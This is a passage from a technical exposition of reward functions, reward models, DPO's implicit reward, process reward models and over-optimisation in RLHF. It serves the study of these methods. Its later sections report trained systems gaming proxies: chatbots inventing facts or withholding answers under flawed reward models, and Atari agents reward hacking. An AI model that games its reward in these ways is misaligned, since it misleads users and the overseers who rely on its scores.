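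The earlier two-state problem shows how much the individual rewards can change. At A, leaving for the end gave 0 and moving to B gave −1. The final action at B gave 10, and the discount factor was 0.9. We can set each state's potential to its value under the best policy, which is 8 for A, 10 for B and 0 for the end. Leaving now gives $0 + 0 - 8 = -8$, moving gives $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 8 = 0$, and the final action gives $10 + 0 - 10 = 0$. These new rewards are the advantages under the best policy, so a system that maximized only the next reward would now choose correctly.

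A designer who knew the best values would not need to train the learner. In the experiments Klassen describes, the potential is a rough guess based on the distance to the goal. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding these rewards produces the same updates as using the potential as the learner's initial estimate of value. So the potential is better thought of as a hint about how to reach the goal than as part of the goal.

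However, these extra rewards can reverse the ranking of unfinished runs. Under the original rewards, a run that has just reached B has a total of −1 so far, which is worse than the 0 for leaving. With the extra rewards, the run that has reached B has a total of 0, and leaving has a total of −8. Bowling and colleagues rank histories of every length, so in their theorem only the scale of the rewards can change. Ng and colleagues can change the rewards in more ways because they only need to preserve the best policy.

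Ng and colleagues also prove that any change other than positive scaling and adding a potential difference can alter the best policy in some environment. More changes preserve the optimal policies if we know the environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set. The course notes *Reward Shaping* extend potentials to tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the potential may change over time. The table applies several changes to the two-state problem, where the original returns are 0 for leaving and 8 for moving.

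| Change | Is the best policy sure to stay the same? | New returns for leaving and moving |
|---|---|---|
| Double every reward | Yes, and likewise for any positive multiple | 0 and 16 |
| Add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ | Yes, if the potential is 0 at the end | −8 and 0 |
| Lower the reward for an action that is never optimal by 100 | Yes, but the ranking of other policies may change | −100 and 8 |
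| Subtract 10 from every reward | Only if all runs have the same length | −10 and −11 |
| Cube the return of each run | Only if chance plays no part | 0 and 512 |
| Reduce the reward of 10 to 1, keeping the rewards in the same order | No | 0 and −0.1 |
| Reduce the discount factor to 0.05 | No | 0 and −0.5 |

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and different rewards can express the same preferences, just as differently worded sentences can describe the same event. On this view, we have to compare two goals by working out which preferences their rewards express, rather than by comparing the numbers directly. Those preferences depend on how the rewards combine over time.

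### Texts that treat the terms as equivalent

These results let us check what happens when a text treats all these functions as the same. Eckersley opens *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* with the phrase "Utility functions or their equivalents" and then lists value functions, objective functions, loss functions, reward functions and preference orderings. Eckersley adds that such functions are central to most current machine learning systems.

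Eckersley's argument relies on theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different people in them. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy a set of appealing principles. One of these is that a huge population with lives barely worth living should not rank above a smaller, very happy one. Each principle requires some populations to be ranked in a particular way, and together these rankings form a cycle. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. They should leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or be uncertain about the ranking.

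The proof needs a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes, and the listed items don't all provide one:

- A utility function over populations does.
- A reward function does if we add a discount factor, compare expected returns, and include in the state who lives and how well.
- A value function ranks states only relative to a policy.
- A loss function can be a utility function with its sign reversed, but the loss that developers use to pretrain a language model scores predictions of text and doesn't rank populations.
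- A preference ordering can be incomplete, which is one of Eckersley's own remedies.

The argument therefore applies to a medical system that allocates doctors' time by maximising a total health score, but training a system with a loss or a reward isn't enough to make the argument apply to it. Later in the paper, Eckersley is more careful and says the problem persists for learned objectives provided the network's output is mathematically a utility function or a total ordering. If the opening list included that condition, the argument would cover fewer systems but would be sound for those it covered.

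Using the words loosely does not always cause an error. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) state in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that they use "reward" and "utility" interchangeably, but their equations have separate symbols for the reward of an event and the utility of a sequence, so none of their results depends on confusing the two.

### Goals that a single number cannot express

Recording more of the past in the state can fix a violation of the fifth axiom, but it doesn't help with goals that violate the first four. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that researchers accept too readily. They don't reject the hypothesis outright, but they want designers to notice what they give up when they write a reward function.

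Their main example is completeness. Some philosophers think that certain values, such as happiness and justice, are incomparable, which is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between a walk on the beach and a good breakfast would choose the walk if it came with an extra dollar, but someone who can't compare the two may still have no preference. A reward function puts every experience on one scale, so it can express indifference but not incomparability. A system that leaves the options unranked still has to do something. Eckersley suggests asking a human, choosing at random or doing nothing, and admits that none of these is ideal.

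Limits on expected harm violate independence. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example. For a concrete one, suppose a delivery company wants to make as many deliveries as possible, provided that expected damage is at most 1. Plan A makes 5 deliveries with no damage, and plan B makes 10 with damage of 2, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the company carries out its chosen plan or stays closed, with no deliveries and no damage. Choosing A gives 2.5 expected deliveries, while choosing B gives 5 with expected damage of 1. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers B. No utility function produces this reversal, so no reward function can either.

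An absolute priority on safety violates continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe gamble. A designer might try a penalty of 1,000, but then a one-in-a-million risk lowers expected return by only 0.001, and any larger benefit outweighs it. Every finite penalty fails in the same way at some small enough probability. Shakerinava and colleagues instead use a reward with two components, comparing policies first by the probability of staying safe and then, if tied, by expected return. This represents the preference exactly, but it may be impractical. Most real actions carry some risk and few carry exactly the same risk, so the second component would rarely affect the choice.

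Other objections to scalar reward are less convincing. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that animals have to keep quantities such as body temperature within lethal limits. It argues that such a drive is a minimum standard to meet rather than an amount to maximise, and concludes that no scalar reward maximised in expectation can represent it. This seems too strong, because the thermostat's reward of 1 inside a temperature range and 0 outside it already describes such a standard, and a designer can cover several quantities by giving 1 only when all of them are within their limits. The objection is more convincing when the standard applies to an average, as in the delivery example.

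*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and recommends eliminating the reward function. It argues, mainly on practical grounds, that maximising reward makes plans hard to interpret and that no known way of breaking up value functions solves a game as large as Zelda when rewards are rare. Even if this is correct, it shows that rewards can be a poor tool for finding a solution, not that they can't express the goal.

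Designers can instead use logical formulas, such as "eventually reach the goal and always avoid the fire", or reward machines, which keep track of the stage a task has reached and change the rewards accordingly. Logical formulas and reward machines can each express a task that the other can't. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and found none that is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, want long-lived agents to go beyond a fixed objective and revise how they weigh delays, risks and competing goals as priorities change.

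Subramani and colleagues also warn developers that many methods for learning rewards from people assume that the desired task has a Markov reward. Some tasks don't, such as visiting exactly one room when the state doesn't record past visits. For such a task, the method will still produce a reward function, but it won't represent what the people wanted.

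## What does a reward model measure?

Developers usually fit reward models to raters' choices between two answers to the same prompt, because comparisons are easier to give than grades. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate. The fitted model still outputs numbers like 7.3, which are easy to mistake for grades.

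### Scores from comparisons

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it in terms of $r(x,y)$, the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

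If two answers score 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people prefer the first 73% of the time. The prediction is the same if they score 102 and 101, because only the difference matters. The training loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula assigned to the rater's choice. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if not. Training lowers the average loss, which stays the same if 100 is added to every score.

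The probability that a gap between two scores implies depends on assumptions about raters. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to the formula: each answer has a fixed underlying score, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the differences between biases follow the logistic distribution. A gap of 1 then means a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scored answer. If the differences followed the standard normal distribution instead, the same gap would mean 84%.

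On either assumption, the gap in scores reflects how reliably raters pick one answer, not how much better it is. Suppose 99% of raters prefer an answer without a glaring typo to the same answer with one, but only 60% prefer an answer with the right drug dose to one with a subtly wrong dose. The formula gives a gap of 4.6 for the typo and 0.4 for the dose, although the dose matters far more. Fine-tuning then raises the average score as though these gaps were differences in von Neumann-Morgenstern utility.

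Some patterns of choice don't fit any set of scores. If raters pick A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they should pick A over C 88% of the time. If they instead split evenly between A and C, no three scores can match all the results. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that such mismatches are typical when raters pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, and that the fitted scores can then reverse the ranking people would give on reflection. Scores that fit well can also differ from that ranking, because a habit of picking familiar formats can fit the formula perfectly.

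### High scores and good answers

We can add any number to the scores of all answers to one prompt, and a different number for the next prompt, without changing the reward model's predictions. Rafailov and colleagues show that such shifts don't change the best policy in fine-tuning either. A score of 8 therefore doesn't show that an answer is good, since the answer may only be the better of two bad ones. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, voters can declare both answers bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout, and found that voters chose this option about 17% of the time. For fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no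 trend in 2024, so people had become harder to satisfy without changing their rankings. A reward model trained only on which answer won can't detect that change.

A high average score from a reward model likewise doesn't show that a chatbot is aligned. A developer can usefully compare two chatbots by scoring their answers to the same prompts with the same reward model. But the scores predict which answers raters would prefer, and both chatbots might still be dishonest or unsafe.

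In practice, developers do compare scores across prompts, for instance when they train only on answers that score above some threshold. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this with six reward models. For five of them, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one part of a dataset kept 46% to 60% in a related dataset. However, each prompt's average score was informative. When the researchers subtracted this average, estimated from separate answers, the selected answers became less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six had learned from pairwise comparisons, so a network can learn something about which prompts have good answers even though the formula doesn't require it to, but users have to check this for their own data.

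Overlooking the difference between a shift and a gap can also cause a false alarm. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a reward model scored identical answers under pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. The scores were systematically higher under the white and male versions. A shift that raises the scores of all answers to a prompt equally has no effect on what the chatbot learns, so this shift alone would not bias training. More worryingly, each answer received a bonus, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, under the version of the prompt that had produced it. Training on these scores would therefore encourage the chatbot to tailor its answers to the user's race or gender.

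### Why fine-tuning is not a search for the highest score

The usual fine-tuning objective combines the average score with a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the chatbot as it was before this stage. The penalty, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they move apart. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty count for more. The solution is

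$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, we take the reference model's probability for each answer and multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, so higher-scoring answers gain at the expense of lower-scoring ones. An answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

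An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this differs from a search. The reference model gives three answers with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 0.6 times acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, which we assume only the third answer has. The scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

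| Method | Probability of the third answer | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Reweighting, β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Reweighting, β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Reweighting, β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Search for the highest score | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so mild reweighting improves the chatbot. As $\beta$ falls, the rare third answer becomes the most common, and a pure search for the highest reward would return it every time.

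The penalty also makes "the chatbot maximises reward" an inaccurate description of the ideal solution. With an ordinary reward function, at least one of the best policies never randomises, but the best policy under the penalty usually does, because the penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities.

Real training may not reach this solution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, edited the reward model partway through training a small language model and measured how features of its answers changed, such as the use of headers and lists. When they varied $\beta$, the changes levelled off at about half of what the formula implies. A simpler rule predicted the changes well. Under this rule, a feature should become more common if, among answers to the same prompt, those with more of it gain more score from the edit. The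 rule correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which its forecasts agreed across six starting models, and it explained 82% of the variation in their size. The researchers left out two of the eight edits because answers under them grew until many hit the length limit. Applying the rule requires only samples of the policy's answers and their scores, with no assumption about what the policy is trying to do.

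### The "implicit reward" of a language model

We can also solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Rafailov and colleagues used this to develop direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO puts the first term into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the score and adjusts the language model directly. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the trained model gives answer A twice as often as the reference model and answer B half as often, the first term is about 0.07 for A and −0.07 for B, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people prefer A 53% of the time. Researchers call this term the implicit reward, and the DPO paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

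The subtitle describes a piece of algebra, though the word "secretly" might suggest a hidden motive. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) explains that every language model defines an implicit reward through the probabilities it gives to answers. Suppose we fine-tune a model on Shakespeare. Its implicit reward for Shakespearean phrasing is high if we compare it with the original model, but its implicit reward for everything is zero if we compare it with itself. If the network has motives, they can't depend on which model we compare it with.

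A high implicit reward doesn't mean that the model is likely to give the answer. Razin and colleagues trained a language model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, the implicit reward was higher for a correct route than for an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, but the model never generated a correct route itself. This can happen because the implicit reward tracks the change in an answer's probability. An answer whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a high implicit reward but still almost never appears.

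Implicit and separate reward models also behave differently in practice, even when trained on the same data with the same loss. In the same study, implicit reward models tended to be less accurate than separate ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, because they depended more on the exact words.

### Outcome reward models, process reward models and critics

For mathematics and other step-by-step reasoning, an outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step to catch faulty reasoning even when the final answer is right. In actor-critic algorithms, the "critic" is the value network that runs beside the reward model. In work on language models, "critic" can also mean a model that checks a solution for errors.

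Developers want a process reward model to check each step of a solution, but they often train it to predict whether the solution will succeed. Human labels for every step are expensive, so a common method has a language model complete the solution several times from a given step and labels the step with the share of completions that reach the right answer. If 3 of 8 do, the label is 0.375. With a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, the label estimates the value of the partial solution under the completing model's policy. The network trained on such labels therefore learns to predict value, though it is still called a reward model. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the method similarly, as approximating the probability of a correct solution from a given state.

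Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, identified this problem in their own work for Alibaba's Qwen team. They write that a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, whereas a value model estimates the chance of eventual success, and that training a process reward model on sampled completions mixes the second task into the first. The model that completes a solution may reach the right answer after a wrong step, or fail after a correct one. The team compared three sources of labels on two tests. The first test was to find the first error in a solution, scored by an F1 that combines success on faulty and on sound solutions. The second was to pick the best of eight solutions, scored only on the final answer.

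| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Picking the best of eight (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The top two rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same solutions. Labels from completions did worst at finding errors and best at picking solutions. The differences on the second test are small, though, and a majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2. We would expect roughly this pattern from a value estimate, which predicts whether the final answer will be right.

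The distinction also affects how to combine the scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying them makes sense. A value estimate already takes earlier steps into account, so multiplying value estimates counts the same doubt several times. For example, estimates of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 have a product of 0.25, even though the last estimate puts the probability of success at 1. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score alone worked better for models trained on completions, while the product or the lowest score worked better for the others.

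To fix this, they counted a step as wrong only if all eight completions failed, and kept only the examples where a language model judge agreed about where the error was. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached an F1 of 73.5. Other researchers still use the raw shares. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), for example, trains a process reward model on about 200,000 solutions with the estimated share as the target. People who compare unfinished work may also be judging how it is likely to turn out, which would mix value into their labels too.

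### Over-optimisation

In the three-answer example, the average score kept rising as $\beta$ fell, while acceptability rose and then dropped. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for human raters, whose time would have cost too much. They used its judgments to train smaller proxy reward models and then optimised against these proxies in two ways, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed these curves:

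$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and then falls. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. The KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance and worked much like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

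For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors have to be especially large among the answers that optimisation selects, like the rare third answer in the example. Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score would keep rising, by half as much as the proxy score.

Over-optimisation still occurs in methods developed since 2022. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, so removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but with diminishing gains.

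More data helps only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue that the achievable improvement grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable improvement by a factor of only about 1.4, and letting $K$ grow much beyond $\log M$ risks over-optimisation without raising it further. The formula fits the results of their experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well, though for the smallest reward model $\log M$ without the square root fits about equally well.

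Over-optimisation doesn't always make a chatbot worse overall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and compared their proxy scores with a gold score, the average of two larger reward models. They found that 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. But the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the KL penalty. The gold score has the limits of any reward model, but separate language model judges agreed with it on about 86% of test pairs.

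The same study compared two equally accurate proxies, which each agreed with the gold standard on 79.8% of held-out pairs. One gave higher scores to confident detail, and chatbots trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97–100% of tests, compared with 83–95% before training. The other gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and chatbots trained on it left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. Neither proxy penalised or rewarded agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, and the chatbots agreed about as often as before. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, likewise concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training results. Developers also need to know which mistakes get high scores, because training will make those mistakes more common.

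## What goes wrong when value is treated as reward?

When raters judge unfinished work by how well they expect it to turn out, a system trained on their judgments earns reward for looking promising as well as for succeeding. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) work out how much harm this can do. In their first example, an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

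In the second case, vegetables are a means to an end. In reinforcement learning terms, they have value because they lead to reward, but they give little or no reward themselves. Marklund and colleagues show that mistaking value for reward can produce the worst possible behaviour, even though high-value states lie on the way to the goal and extra reward for reaching them could help a system get there.

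### A goal that is slow to reach again

Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states. In the common state, which gives a reward of 0, the agent can wait or try to move on, and each try succeeds with probability $\epsilon$. Success leads to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. There the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and then sends the agent back to the common state. The run never ends, so they compare policies by their average reward per step.

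Suppose $M$ is 20 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. Leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, so a full round takes 102 steps and earns $20 - 1 = 19$. This is about 0.19 per step, the best possible average. The worst possible average is −1, which the agent gets by going to the intermediate state and staying there.

Now suppose the proxy reward is correct except that it gives 1 at the intermediate state. A full round earns 21 under the proxy, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever, and its true average reward is −1.

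The failure occurs only if the goal is hard to revisit. If $\epsilon$ were 1, a full round would take three steps and earn 7 per step under the proxy, so the agent would keep returning to the goal. The intermediate state must also be easy to occupy. If the agent couldn't stay there, it would collect the extra reward only once per round, and the best policy under the proxy would again be the right one. The amount of harm depends on the true reward at the intermediate state. If that were 0.15 instead of −1, staying there would do very little harm.

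### How much confusion is enough?

Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if, after rescaling, it is a mixture of the two:

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*, \qquad c > 0,\; 0 < \beta \le 1$$

The constants $c$ and $k$ are there because changing the scale or the zero of the rewards doesn't affect which policy has the highest average reward. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. $V_*$ is the value of a state under the best policy, meaning the total reward from that state onwards after subtracting the best average reward at each step.

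If we set the value of the common state to 0, the intermediate state has a value of 18.6, because starting there saves an average of 100 steps, each worth about 0.19. The goal has a value of 19.8. The proxy that gives 1 at the intermediate state has a degree of about 0.10, so it is equivalent to a mixture of 90% true reward and 10% value. A degree just above 0.06 is enough to make staying at the intermediate state the best policy under the proxy, whereas at 0.05 the agent would still go on to the goal.

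This threshold is roughly $1/M + \epsilon$, so it falls as the goal becomes more rewarding and slower to reach again. Theorem 1 shows that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the policy that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1 once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. This can happen even when the proxy is mostly true reward, because the intermediate state's value is so much larger than its reward that a small share of value turns a cost into a gain. The theorem doesn't imply that 6% conflation is dangerous elsewhere, since in any one version of the example a low enough degree does no harm.

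### How value gets into a learned reward

Designers can cause this problem by writing rewards for intermediate steps, but Marklund and colleagues concentrate on rewards learned from people's choices. They assume that a rater who compares two clips of behaviour adds up the rewards in each clip and then adds the value of the state where it ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V_*(s_T)$$

They call this the bootstrapped return. The usual training method, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula, assumes instead that only the rewards inside the clips matter. Theorem 2 covers the case where raters judge by the bootstrapped return but the method makes this assumption. If every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together, then with unlimited data the learned reward function is the value function plus a constant.

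In the three-state example, a rater might compare two clips that start at the intermediate state, one that stays there and one that moves to the goal. Both start with a reward of −1, but the first ends at the intermediate state, which has a value of 18.6, and the second ends at the goal, which has a value of 19.8. Under the formula, raters will prefer the goal about 77% of the time. The training method then infers that the goal's reward is only 1.2 higher than the intermediate state's, although the true difference is 21.

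Theorem 3 applies this to the whole example. As Marklund and colleagues prove, a reward function learned in this way leads to the worst policy whenever

$$M > \frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the right-hand side is about 1.01. The trip to the goal is only worth making if $M$ is above 1, so the learned reward fails in almost every case where the goal is worth reaching. Theorems 2 and 3 only cover comparisons of single steps. Marklund and colleagues say that with longer clips the method would learn a mixture of reward and value and still lead to severe misalignment, but they don't prove this.

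One possible remedy is to train the reward model on the assumption that raters think ahead. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), an earlier paper by Marklund and Van Roy, shows that if people choose by bootstrapped return, a system that models their choices this way can infer their goals, whatever they believe about the future. But Marklund and colleagues warn that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult in practice, and in their example a small remaining error still causes the failure.

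### When people judge decisions

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) suggest instead that raters judge how good the decisions in a clip were. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, because it ends before the car hits the wall, but most people would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues measure the quality of decisions by regret, the total amount by which a clip's actions fall short of the best available ones, which is the sum of the optimal advantages with the sign reversed.

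They tested this with a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, where reaching the destination gave a reward of 50 and hitting a sheep gave −50. After training people to play and removing those who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for the sum of rewards, and 0.69 for guessing. This means the two models gave people's choices a typical probability of about 57% and 54%. Regret predicted better but still left most of the variation unexplained. When the difference in rewards between two clips was held fixed, people still tended to prefer the clip with the larger improvement in state value, with a correlation of about 0.3.

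Raters' judgments of decisions can also identify the best action when their judgments of outcomes can't. Suppose a safe action gives 0, and a risky one gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11, and the safe one is better if the prize is 9. Raters who always choose the better outcome will rank the prize above 0 and 0 above the loss in both cases, so their choices can't be used to tell which action is best. As in economics, knowing how someone ranks outcomes isn't enough to tell how they would rank gambles. Raters who judge the decisions would prefer the risky action in the first case and the safe one in the second. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret always contains enough information to recover the best policies. In the delivery game, though, both methods led to near-optimal policies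 when they had enough data, and regret mainly helped when data was scarce.

When the outcomes of actions are certain, the regret account and Marklund and colleagues' account predict the same choices between two clips that start in the same state. In that case, regret equals the value of the starting state minus the bootstrapped return, and the starting value cancels. What the training method learns then depends on the reward model's inputs. A reward model that receives only the state the agent reaches learns value, as in Theorem 2, while one that receives the state and the action taken there can learn advantage.

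### Why advantage is safer than value

In a follow-up, Knox and colleagues examine what happens when developers learn the optimal advantage and then mistake it for reward. If the advantages are exact, the best policies stay the same. The highest advantage in every state is 0, so no policy can earn a total above 0, and a policy earns 0 only by always taking a best action. The discount factor doesn't change which policies are best, because the best possible future total is 0 from every state.

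The three-state example, again with $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, shows the contrast with value. The table gives the average per step when each quantity is used as the reward.

| Quantity used as reward | Always move on | Stay at the intermediate state | Which is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.19 | −1 | Move on |
| Proxy that gives 1 at the intermediate state | 0.21 | 1 | Stay |
| Optimal value | 0.38 | 18.6 | Stay |
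| Optimal advantage | 0 | −1.19 | Move on |

When value is used as reward, the agent receives 18.6 for every step it spends in the intermediate state. Advantage includes value only as the change from one state to the next, as potential-based shaping does. If the agent stays put, that change is zero, so the agent only incurs the step penalty and forgoes the average reward it could have earned elsewhere.

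Learned advantages contain errors, however, and one kind of error can't be detected from the data. Suppose a robot can either go through a door, which ends the run and has an advantage of 0, or wait, which has an advantage of −1. Adding 2 to both numbers changes none of the predicted preferences. But if the numbers are used as rewards, going through the door now earns 2 once, while waiting earns 1 at every step, so without discounting the best policy is to wait forever. A robot that simply chose the action with the higher number would still go through the door.

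Knox and colleagues found that this kind of error explains when the two ways of using the learned function differ. They looked at loops, sequences that begin and end in the same state. A policy that maximises the learned function as reward will never end the run if any loop has a positive total, and will always end it if every loop has a negative total. Either tendency can be wrong for the task. They ran 1,080 tests on 90 small grid worlds with different amounts and kinds of preference data. Treating the learned advantage as reward gave a different result from choosing the highest advantage directly in only 75 tests, and in 73 of those the loop totals correctly predicted which method did better.

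When Knox and colleagues shifted the learned function so that its maximum in every state was 0, the differences disappeared. They don't recommend this shift, because it could change the best policy if raters had been judging rewards after all. They prefer to add steps after the end of a run, all with reward 0, to the clips that people compare. This brought the highest advantages closer to 0, but they warn that training still often introduces an arbitrary bias for or against ending a run. In 100 grid worlds, though, the mistake helped a standard learning algorithm learn faster than it did from the true reward, because the learned advantages show immediately which action is best.

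Knox and colleagues use these results to reinterpret chatbot training. If the score is a reward, aiming only for a high score on the next answer is hard to justify in a long conversation. It makes sense if the score is an advantage, because the answer with the highest advantage is the best choice for the whole conversation. The reinterpretation assumes that people rate chatbot answers the way they rated clips of a delivery game. Even if they do, developers who start adding up scores over many turns will have to deal with the unknown constant, which could make a chatbot prolong conversations or cut them short.

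### Ladders, boats and bicycles

The best-known cases with a learned reward come from Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine video games, using reward models fitted to comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. When they froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch, the results were much worse in three games, *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, with the predicted reward rising while the actual game score fell. They call this reward hacking. More specifically, it is specification gaming, which means scoring well through an unintended solution without tampering with the scoring mechanism.

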